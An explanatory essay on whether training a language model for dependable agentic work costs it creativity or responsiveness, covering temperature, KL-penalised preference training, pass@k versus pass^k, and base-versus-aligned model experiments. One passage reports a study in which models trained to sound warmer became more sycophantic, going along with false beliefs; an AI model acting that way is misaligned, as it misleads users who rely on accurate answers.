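# Capability and controllability in general-purpose and dedicated agentic language models

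## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Most people first used these models as chatbots, which reply to what people type. Companies now also sell them as agents, which carry out tasks with little or no supervision, such as fixing software or operating a web browser. One fairly simple argument is that a single model cannot do both jobs well, because training it to act dependably as an agent makes it duller or less adaptable in conversation. On this view, developers should train separate models for agentic work.

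Suppose a shop uses an agent to process refunds overnight, unsupervised. A customer returns a kettle after 25 days, within the shop's 30-day limit, so the agent should approve the refund. It should make the same decision if it handles the case again from scratch, or if the customer writes "this thing is junk, money back pls" instead of a polite paragraph. An agent that gets nine in ten such cases right is worse than it sounds, because the shop cannot tell in advance which cases it will get wrong.

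A writer might use the same model to help with a ghost story. If the writer dislikes the first opening and asks for another, a repeat of the first would be useless. If the writer's messages are clipped and gloomy, the model may do well to match that tone. *The Agent Trilemma*, from the business newsletter The Profit Elevator, similarly says that random input may be just what an author needs when plotting a novel. Much of what would be a fault in the refund agent is useful here, though some details, such as the heroine's name, should stay the same between chapters.

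### How developers make a chatbot, and then an agent

Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text.

Everything developers do to the model after this is called post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. First comes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to answer prompts by training on examples paired with good answers. Next comes preference alignment, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

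Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, software checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Because the software rewards only answers that work, this training could affect a model's writing quite differently from training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people like to read.

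Users and operators can also change how varied a trained model's output is without training it further. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one word. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "door" 80% and "window" 20%, those figures stay the same at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, "door" rises to about 94%, and at 2 it falls to about 67%. At zero, the software always takes the most likely word.

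Outputs may vary in practice even at a temperature of zero, which in principle should give the same output every time. Beren (2023) noted this variation in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, an essay about building programs out of calls to language models, and attributed it to speed optimisations in the software that runs on graphics chips.

A developer could run one model at a low temperature to process refunds and at a high temperature to write ghost stories, so anyone arguing for separate models has to show that training changes something temperature cannot restore. Training might do this if it makes the interesting continuations so unlikely that raising the temperature produces mostly nonsense. A low temperature also does little for a refund agent that makes mistakes when a request is reworded, because the new wording produces different probabilities to begin with.

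An agent is a model plus some fairly ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, for example to look up an order. The scaffolding runs the request and adds the result to the model's next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The model can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window.

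Agency is a matter of degree. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a system more agentic as its goals and environment grow more complex, and as it plans, adapts and acts more independently. A system that carries out a cyber intrusion is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

A model that is usually right can still fail often when it works in a loop, because each step is another chance for error. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time. In a chat, the user catches many of these errors. Without a user, small errors can lead an agent away from its task. A contributor to the forum thread *Why don't we currently have AI agents?* observed that people who try to build an agent discover how much they had relied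 on their own feedback and repeated attempts.

### Three things that "controllability" can mean

People who call a model controllable usually mean that it reliably does what its user or operator intends. That covers at least three properties, which people who argue for separate models tend to conflate.

Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task runs again under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes, and averaging the results over tasks. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, by design, because they want to measure consistency separately from capability, which is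 what a model can do at its best or on average. They use a separate score for whether the agent takes similar actions on each run, and they concede that such similarity may be less desirable in open-ended creative work.

Prompt robustness means keeping the same performance when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should have the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate on reworded instructions by the rate on the originals, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another test of agents, points out that real customers also reorder their conditions, add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through. It treats consistency and robustness as separate dimensions, because an agent can give the same result every time on one phrasing and still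 fail on another.

Responsiveness means changing the output when the user changes what they ask for, including the tone, style and emphasis. Neither the consistency score nor the prompt robustness score above measures it. A program that approved every refund, whatever the customer wrote, would get perfect scores on both.

Robustness and responsiveness are compatible by definition, since a robust model ignores differences that don't matter and a responsive one acts on differences that do. A competent shop clerk does both. Problems arise with cues that are noise in one job and information in the other. The anger in "this thing is junk" should not affect whether the refund goes through, but the same anger in a message about the ghost story might be a good guide to the scene the writer wants. The question is therefore whether training teaches a model to ignore such cues only during agentic work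 or everywhere.

The term "creativity" needs similar care. Researchers often measure output diversity instead, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Diversity is easier to measure, but a string of random words is diverse and worthless. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* also points out that the usual measures compare words and phrasings, so they cannot easily distinguish a model with fewer ideas from one that expresses the same range of ideas in less varied wording.

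### The argument in five steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agents that work unattended need consistency and prompt robustness.
2. Training a model for these properties lowers its creativity or its responsiveness.
3. People who use the model as a chatbot therefore lose something they value.
4. So one model cannot serve both uses well.
5. Models trained for agentic settings can serve those settings well, which leaves developers free to train chatbots for conversation.

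Measurements of agents at work are relevant to the argument's first step, which looks obvious for refunds but less so elsewhere. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a co-author of the Rabanser paper, argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that the harm errors do explains much of why agents work for some tasks and not others. In his experience, tools that research a question and write a report are more useful than an agent that shops on the web. A reader can discard a weak paragraph more easily than a shopper can undo a wrong purchase. An agent that does research may also need to come up with something new, in which case a model that had lost its inventiveness would be a poor agent too.

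The second step calls for controlled experiments that compare the same model before and after a given kind of training, with everything else held fixed. The kind of training matters a great deal. Gwern, in *Mode collapse*, blames reinforcement learning from human feedback for making OpenAI's chat models "boring & uncreative", and describes this as partly deliberate tuning for commercial use. If that is right, much of the damage came from turning base models into chatbots, before anyone trained them as agents. The argument needs evidence that practice on refund tasks narrows a model's writing, and evidence that human ratings do so is only weak support for that.

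The third step depends on what users notice and prefer. Someone who asks for one ghost story cannot tell that thousands of other people got nearly the same one. A measured fall in diversity could therefore be real and yet bother hardly any users, though a writer who asks for ten openings in a row would quickly notice it.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three, because a loss can be real but small. Developers might also train one model to behave differently in different settings, so that it is strict when the operator's instructions describe a refund desk and loose when they describe a writing partner. Settling this requires training one model for both jobs and comparing it with two specialists trained on comparable budgets.

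Some evidence suggests that training for one use can affect qualities that the other needs. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to sound friendlier became more likely to go along with false beliefs, such as the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. This is the reverse of the harm described in the argument, because a quality meant to please chatbot users made the models somewhat less dependable. It still makes a conflict between the two uses more plausible.

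Evidence on the fifth step comes from how specialised models perform and what AI companies choose to build, including OpenAI's Codex models for programming. Companies' choices are hard to interpret because running two product lines costs money whether or not the models are better. The categories also overlap. Goedecke, in *Giving LLMs a personality is just good engineering*, describes GPT-5.2 as designed for chat and Claude Opus 4.6 as designed for long-running agentic work, yet people chat with the Claude model and run agents on the GPT one. A dedicated agentic model is best thought of as one whose post-training is aimed mainly at agentic work, which is a difference of degree. The fifth step could also be true while the fourth is false, since specialised models might do excellent work and a general-purpose model might match them.

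### Where the idea came from

The pieces of the argument appeared separately, beginning with the agent experiments of spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT (also written AutoGPT), which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user supplied a goal, and the program had the model split it into subtasks, work through them and write further prompts for itself. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, built BabyAGI, a similar program in which the model kept extending and reordering a to-do list. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* reports that Nakajima's published version was 105 lines of code. Both programs added new software around an existing model that OpenAI had tuned for conversation.

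People were more impressed by what the agents might become than by what they could already do. Fast Company Middle East reports that when the developer Sully Omar had an agent do market research on waterproof shoes, it got sidetracked by shoelaces. Omar complained that agents could not tell when they were repeating themselves. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly described agents that got distracted, went in circles and left things half-finished, and he found that positive reports mostly concerned things GPT-4 could do without the loop. These anecdotes show that the agents were unreliable, but not that chat training was the cause, since a weak model would lose track of its task whatever its training.

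Beren's essay, from April of that year, came closer to the tension behind the argument, which is between reliability and flexibility. Programs built from long chains of model calls need reliable parts, and language models were unreliable. Yet Beren also called their flexibility unmatched, because a model will attempt almost any task someone can put into words. Beren proposed better prompts, models and tuning, along with heavy error correction. Beren also expected future programs to call on many models of different sizes and specialisations, but gave cost as the reason, since an easy operation can go to the smallest model that handles it reliably.

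By November 2024 the large developers had begun to train models directly for use as agents. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *From Optimizing for People to Optimizing for Machines* (2024) that developers had mostly tuned models to answer people's questions, but were now increasingly optimising them to use tools, write plans and reflect on their own output as well. In his view, developers first get agentic behaviour by prompting. A few with very valuable applications then fine-tune a model for their own tools, which makes it significantly more reliable. When enough developers want the same ability, the big providers build it into their general models.

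Ng's letter supports only part of the argument. Its remark about fine-tuning for particular tools lends some support to the fifth step, at least for narrow jobs. But Ng did not claim that training for agents makes a model less creative, or call for separate models. The letter describes abilities added to models that consumers also use, and Ng expected the advanced reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview to help both groups.

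In *What's the difference between a chatbot and an agent?*, David Shapiro explicitly calls for a new kind of model. Shapiro compares a language model to an engine, a chatbot to a car and an agent to an aeroplane, and argues that today's agents are cars with wings bolted on, because developers train them to wait for a human message and take turns, then ask them to pursue goals alone. Shapiro wants models that are "agentic from the ground up", with conversation as an optional module, and expects most of them never to see a message from a human.

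Shapiro offers an analogy but no measurements, and admits that the current approach mostly works. The complaint is also the reverse of the argument's second step. Shapiro thinks that chat training produces awkward agents, whereas the argument requires that agent training produces poor chatbots, and either could be true without the other.

*The CAP theorem for AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the trade-off more bluntly. It takes its name from a proven result about distributed databases, which can guarantee only two of three desirable properties at once. The post claims that no agent can be autonomous, reliable and creative all at once, and it tells builders to pick two. It describes this claim as less rigorous than the original theorem. It also leaves open the option of giving up some autonomy and having a person or another outside check verify the work, which requires no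 new model.

Ng described a shift in training, Shapiro called for a new class of model, and the LessWrong post asserted a trade-off, but none of them made the full five-step argument.

### Why the answer matters for forecasts

Forecasters usually predict when agents will do skilled work unsupervised by extrapolating from the models on sale. If those models are compromises between two uses, dependable agents could arrive sooner than the trend implies, once developers build a separate model for each use. Separate models won't speed this up if the two uses don't really conflict, and dependability will have to improve as slowly as everything else.

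The stakes are highest for AI research itself, since automating it could speed up all the rest. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers about what stood in the way. All four who discussed reliability said that somebody has to inspect an unreliable system's work, which can take up the time the system saved. Two named novelty, because models struggled with tasks far from anything in their training data. Eight people is a small sample, and models have improved enormously since 2024. Still, the combination of these two obstacles is a problem for the fifth step. A refund agent can do without inventiveness, but if training for dependability reduces it, a dedicated agentic model might remove the first obstacle for an automated researcher and make the second one worse.

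## What theory says about variety, robustness and specialisation

The argument's second step, that training a model for dependability makes it somewhat less creative or responsive, has some mathematical support. Researchers can write a training method's goal as a formula, work out which model would meet that goal perfectly, and see how varied its answers would be. For training on human ratings, that model's answers would not vary much. The result is less clear for training on checkable tasks, which is closer to how developers train agents.

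### Why training on human ratings narrows a model's answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model gives each answer a score, called a reward, that predicts how much human raters would like it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that if a developer maximised only the average reward, the optimal model would give the same highest-scoring answer to a prompt every time. This is true even if the reward captures human taste perfectly, because any lower-scoring answer would reduce the average.

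Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt x, they try to maximise

average r(x,y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

Here r is the reward, p(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, and p_base(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the same answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p_base) over the answers the model now gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

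Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into the average of r − β·log(p/p_base). This equals −β times the average of log(p / (p_base·exp(r/β))). Apart from a constant, that is −β times the divergence between p and a distribution proportional to p_base·exp(r/β). A divergence can't go below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible model is

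p(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one.

Suppose a model knows three ways to open a ghost story.

| Opening | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A creaking door | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.925 |
| A letter from a dead aunt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.075 |
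| A lighthouse with no keeper | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |

With β at 1, the model still uses all three openings. With β at 0.1, the lighthouse appears in about one story in 8,000, although the raters' preference against it was much weaker than that suggests. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that a difference of d in reward means odds of exp(d) to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. On that assumption, raters would choose the door over the lighthouse 69% of the time and the door over the letter 55% of the time.

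*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper calculates that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that started out equally likely, a perfectly trained model with β at 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. In the ghost story example, lowering β to 0.01 would leave the letter in about one story in 800 million.

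Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the penalty, although without any penalty the collapse would be total. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The two accounts are compatible because the penalty has two effects. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it keeps the model close to text to which the starting model assigns high probability. One number, β, controls both effects, so a developer who lowers it to give the reward more influence also weakens the protection for variety.

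Slocum and colleagues propose a separate number for each job. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the rewards so that every answer above a chosen quality threshold becomes equally likely. The narrowing therefore comes from the standard training method, which developers could replace.

### Why temperature cannot undo it

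Training on ratings can resemble lowering the temperature, but it shifts probability towards the answers raters like rather than those the model already favours. If the door and the lighthouse swapped rewards, training with β at 0.1 would raise the lighthouse from 20% to 83%. No temperature setting could do that, because temperature never changes which answer is most likely. If raters liked all three openings equally, training would leave them at 50%, 30% and 20%, since equal rewards cancel out. A temperature of 0.5, applied to whole answers, would move them to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

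An operator who turns the temperature up after training therefore doesn't get the starting model back. Raising it to 10 would weaken the reward's influence tenfold, as intended, but it would also flatten the starting model's probabilities, which keep nonsense rare. Leaving rewards aside, a string of gibberish that was a billion times less likely than a good sentence would become only about eight times less likely.

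In practice the software applies temperature to each word in turn, so an odd word can appear anywhere and disrupt the text that follows. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a small chat model to 1.4, one of its stories about a doctor turned into non-words and fragments of computer code. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model roughly as much variety as its training data, as measured by entropy, but the output was a worse match for the data themselves.

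Human ratings may also contain a bias that acts like a lower temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the answer a base model considered more likely tended to get the higher helpfulness score. If the reward includes a bonus of α·log p_base for typical text, the formula raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect on whole answers as a temperature of 0.5. Because β is usually small, even a slight preference for familiar text can have a large effect, especially for stories and jokes, where many answers are about equally good.

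### Why checkable tasks are a different case

When software checks the work, the reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. All successful answers then have the same reward, so the formula keeps them in their original proportions. Suppose a model is asked to write a small program, and 45% of its answers are correct and use a loop, 5% are correct and use a library function, and the other 50% are faulty. Perfect training with β at 0.1 would almost eliminate the faulty answers. The loop would rise to about 90% of answers and the library function to about 10%, which keeps the original ratio of nine to one.

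In this ideal case the model stops making mistakes and keeps its existing variety among good answers, but doesn't gain any. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that no value of β will make a rare correct answer as likely as a common one while their rewards are equal.

In practice, the model learns only from the attempts it makes. If it tries the programming task eight times, there is a 66% chance that it never uses the library function. In that case, the library function gets no reinforcement, while the loop probably does. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) similarly attributes the narrowing in ordinary reinforcement learning to optimisation, since the optimal model would keep the ratios. The paper adds that developers don't always use the penalty and rarely train until the model stops changing.

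A different way of training on the same tasks can reduce the variety of a model's solutions even in theory. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given a correct solution and uses it to grade the model's own attempts word by word. Attempts that resemble this sample solution get better grades. The sample is usually a common kind of solution, so the solutions the model already produces most often also tend to be graded higher. In their toy problem, with 100 possible actions and two equally good regions, ordinary reinforcement learning with any penalty covered both regions, but self-distillation settled on whichever region the starting model slightly favoured, however strong the penalty.

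A heavier penalty can protect variety, but its effect on success depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a strong penalty (β = 0.3) with a method that has the model rehearse correct solutions it found earlier. On PantryPlan, the penalty gave more variety than rehearsal and slightly more success. On MathIR, the penalised model solved only 21% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82% with rehearsal. The model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

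These results fit the argument for separate models rather badly. Training on human ratings, which developers use to make chatbots pleasant, has the strongest built-in tendency to make a model's outputs alike. Training on checkable tasks, the more natural way to make an agent dependable, narrows a model's outputs mostly through incidental features of the training process. A developer who kept agentic training out of a chatbot would still have the larger theoretical problem, which comes from the human ratings.

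### One success or every success

The refund desk and the ghost story writer also need different things from repeated attempts. Programmers who test code-writing models often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Both measures are averages over tasks.

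Two agents can have the same average success rate of 80% but differ in consistency. The first has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task, so its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, and its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The second always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 0.8 on both measures. A programmer who can run the code and keep whichever version works would choose the first agent. A shop would want the second, because it could learn which cases to send to a human.

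To estimate pass^k and pass@k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. For pass^k, they calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c,k)/C(n,k). For pass@k, they subtract from one the share that contain only failures. They then average both results over the tasks.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two imaginary ones. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks on an average try, but only about 25% on all eight tries. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. Much of the inconsistency must therefore have come from a subset of the tasks, while the agent solved others almost every time.

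Variety clearly helps pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, but 60% of the answers that raters preferred used classical methods. A model that kept the raters' proportions would have a 92% chance of trying coordinates at least once in five attempts. Training with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1 would cut that chance to about 8% if the starting model was equally likely to use either method.

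But an agent can word its replies differently in every trial and still get a perfect pass^k score, because τ-bench checks only whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent told the customer the necessary facts. Dependability means keeping the model to acceptable outcomes, and in many jobs many different answers are acceptable.

The choice between these measures also doesn't depend simply on whether a system is a chatbot or an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same quality every time. Pass@k suits a coding agent that can test ten solutions before submitting one, at least for the search. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs a correct answer on the first try.

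### Long tasks and the value of recovery

Because errors accumulate over a long task, a small improvement in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the chance of completing it. If errors are independent, raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises its completion rate on a 50-step task from 61% to 95%.

The calculation assumes that any error makes the task fail. If the 99% agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors with no lasting harm, only one error in ten counts, and it does as well as the 99.9% agent. If it repairs half of them, it completes the task 78% of the time. Learning to recover can therefore raise the completion rate as much as a tenfold cut in mistakes, although some mistakes, such as sending money to the wrong account, are hard to reverse.

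Despite the case against it, variety can also help an agent recover from failure. An agent that retries a failed step in exactly the same way will often fail again for the same reason, so it needs other approaches to fall back on. Rabanser and colleagues count retries and fallbacks after a tool fails as part of robustness.

Errors may not be independent, which can raise or lower the share of tasks an agent completes. An agent that fails every step of 1% of its tasks, and no step of the others, also has a 99% success rate per step, yet it completes 99% of its tasks. But Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting vs. Acting* that a language model reads its own earlier output as it continues, so one mistake can make the next more likely.

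Li and colleagues also give a deeper reason why acting well might require less variety. A plan is useful only if the planner can predict its own later steps. A base model draws each word from a wide range of plausible continuations, so it can't predict where its text will be 200 words later. They suggest that training on human ratings makes a model's future output easier for it to predict. They found that Llama 2 models with this training repeated the same long phrases across answers to the same prompt, and they interpret these phrases as a kind of outline.

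This isn't good support for the argument, because the paper doesn't compare agents with chatbots. Its "agent models" are mostly chatbots such as Llama 2 Chat, and it compares them with base models, which hardly anyone uses for conversation. If its reasoning is right, a chatbot that writes a coherent essay has already lost much of what an agent would lose.

### How robustness can cost responsiveness

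Agents also have to cope with the same request worded in different ways. In principle, a model could be robust to differences in wording and still respond to differences in meaning, if it correctly worked out what each request meant, including its tone where tone matters to the job, and acted only on that.

Training doesn't give the model m(x), though, so the model has to learn from examples which differences matter. Suppose a crude system treats two requests as equivalent when they share enough words. "I'd like to return the kettle I bought 25 days ago" differs by one digit from the same sentence with 35 days, which is past the shop's 30-day limit. It shares no words with "this thing is junk, money back pls", which may come from the same customer on the same day. The developer can't fix both errors by adjusting the matching rule, because a rule loose enough to cover the rude message will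 also ignore the digit.

For that system, any gain in robustness reduces responsiveness. A system that interprets meaning more accurately could be both more robust and more responsive, so the trade-off should shrink as models become more capable, but it may not disappear.

Image recognition researchers call the overcautious version of this error excessive invariance. A classifier that has learned to ignore small changes to a handwritten digit may still classify a 3 as a 3 after a few pen strokes have turned it into an 8. Standard robustness tests miss this because they only include changes that should not affect the classification.

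Agentic training could lead to the same error. If a developer rewards the same refund decision for polite and angry requests, a model can earn full reward by ignoring anger only in refund decisions or by ignoring it everywhere. The reward alone does not favour the narrower behaviour.

### One model that behaves differently in each job

The main theoretical reply to the argument is that a model's output can depend on which job it is given. In the formula for the best possible model, every term depends on the prompt x, so the best distribution over ghost stories depends only on how the developer scores ghost stories, not on the rewards for refund requests. If the developer scores each kind of prompt by its own standard, ideal training produces one model that matches each specialist at that specialist's job.

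*Verbalized Sampling* gives a reason to think that a model can retain variety even when it seems to have lost it. A model asked for a coffee joke five separate times may give the same joke each time, but if it is asked once for five jokes, each with its probability, the most likely answer is a varied list. The model's behaviour has narrowed much less for the second kind of prompt than for the first.

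The reply depends on the model having enough capacity for both behaviours. Li and colleagues argue that, under fixed capacity, some trade-off between predicting text and acting is unavoidable because the ideal behaviours differ, but they don't prove this or estimate how large the trade-off is. A very small model might well have to compromise, but for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, telling whether it is handling refunds or writing a ghost story seems easy.

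Leakage is probably the more serious problem. The formula treats each prompt separately, but real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so training on refunds can also change how the model writes stories. Developers normally apply the penalty to the prompts they train on, so if those include no stories, the penalty does not directly protect storytelling. Mixing creative prompts into the training should help, and experiments that train one model for both jobs can measure how much leakage remains.

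The context may also be ambiguous. A user might ask a coding agent for five unusual designs and then tell it to build one, without saying where the brainstorming ends. Li and colleagues note that prompts almost never specify the desired behaviour completely. Using separate models does not remove this difficulty, because someone still has to decide which model receives the message. If the user decides by opening a particular app, the company could instead use a single model and tell it which app the user opened.

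A single product can also switch between models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine a base model with its post-trained version and choose between them at each word. They argue that no fixed balance of variety and quality suits every task, and that a single model is a poor way to get both. Their system supports specialisation to some extent, but both models contribute to the same answer, and neither was trained for agentic work.

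We can't calculate from theory how large any of these effects is in the models people use. Applying the formula would require knowing the rewards, the value of β and the starting probabilities, and assuming that training came close to its optimum. Even the direction of an effect isn't certain for a given model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models' answers are more varied than the data they should match.

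## Experiments on whether alignment training reduces creativity

Meta and some other developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it. Researchers can give both the same prompts to test whether post-training makes a model's answers more alike, and it usually does. They call this training alignment and the resulting assistant the aligned model. Most of the aligned models in these experiments are chatbots, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much agentic training would reduce creativity.

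The early comparisons used small models. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, tested the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion parameters. Each version invented 100 customers and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch, and the chat version's customers were more alike. Each version also completed the prompt "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat version's completions fell into distinct clusters, and when Mohammadi altered a completion partway through, the text gradually returned to its usual form. Mohammadi suggested using base models for fiction and marketing, and aligned models for customer support.

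*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used five pairs of 7B models to simulate groups of people matching words to colours and judging which animals or politicians were most alike. In four pairs, both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison mostly measured the effect of preference training. The preference-trained models generally showed less variety between simulated people, and no model of either kind came close to the variety among real people.

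### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned versions of it, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One is Meta's own assistant. The other three were trained with Tulu 3, an openly published recipe. The first had only instruction tuning, the second also had preference training, and the third had the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

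The first test was to ask each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Each number should come up about 9% of the time, but the aligned models strongly favoured 7, as people tend to do. The base model also slightly favoured 7, so alignment seems to have magnified an existing bias. By a standard statistical measure, the aligned models were roughly ten times or more further from an even spread than the base model. Adjusting the temperature did not fix this.

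The gap narrowed when the models gave ten numbers in a single answer. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, largely because they avoided repeats. The aligned models' lists most often included no repeats, while ten random draws from 0 to 10 most often included three.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an even stronger bias. When asked to choose at random with equal probabilities, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could correctly describe the distribution they were supposed to follow. On some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times more likely than an alternative, and raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

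A program that needs a random number can get one elsewhere, so West and Potts also tested games in which predictable players lose. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against an opponent that could read its move probabilities and pick the best counter. A perfectly random player would break even. The larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's assistant of the same size won 17% and lost 67%. In a hide-and-seek game with seven hiding places, where a random hider escapes 86% of the time, the larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time and its aligned versions between 31% and 53%. Ordinary opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so these figures exaggerate how often a model would lose in practice. But an agent that bargains for its user may need to be hard to predict, as West and Potts point out, so becoming more predictable could hurt agents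 as well as chatbots.

For the poetry test, the larger base model and two of its aligned versions wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People recruited online compared pairs of poems in separate tasks for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each contest had 15 poems, five from each model, and 60 comparisons. The models won the following numbers of contests.

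| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's assistant | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Full Tulu recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the poems from aligned models had more about aroma and the morning. A poem's rank for originality had almost no correlation with its rank for preference (−0.08), while its rank for pleasantness had a modest one (0.34). If the people who rate training examples have similar tastes, training on their ratings would push a model towards pleasant poems and do little to keep it original.

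West and Potts chose contests because people tend to judge art by its best examples. The base model's typical poem did much worse than its best, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference. The base model might therefore suit someone willing to read many drafts and keep one, but probably not someone who wants a single poem. It won every contest for originality, but with only four topics and 60 poems, that result is suggestive at best.

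### How much of the lost variety was useful

A base model can score well on diversity by rambling. Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 8B, using open-ended prompts from real chats. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and used a program to group answers that gave the user essentially the same thing. The base model averaged 8.13 groups and the aligned model 2.58, so the base model was 3.15 times as diverse. A separate quality-scoring model gave the base model 1.28 and the aligned model 7.62. That is 5.95 times as high, though this ratio isn't very meaningful because it depends on where the scale puts its zero. But the gap is wide enough that many of the base model's eight kinds of answer were probably useless.

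Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that alignment loses very little of value. They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B to answer 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was. As in other studies, the chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's. They then looked for base answers containing material that the chat answer lacked, and GPT-4 rated most of these unhelpful.

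The chat model's answers to the controversial questions were also about eleven times as long and much more likely to present both sides. The base model usually took one side, so a user would have had to ask several times to hear the other. Lake and colleagues conclude that much of the variety once found across different answers had moved into each answer.

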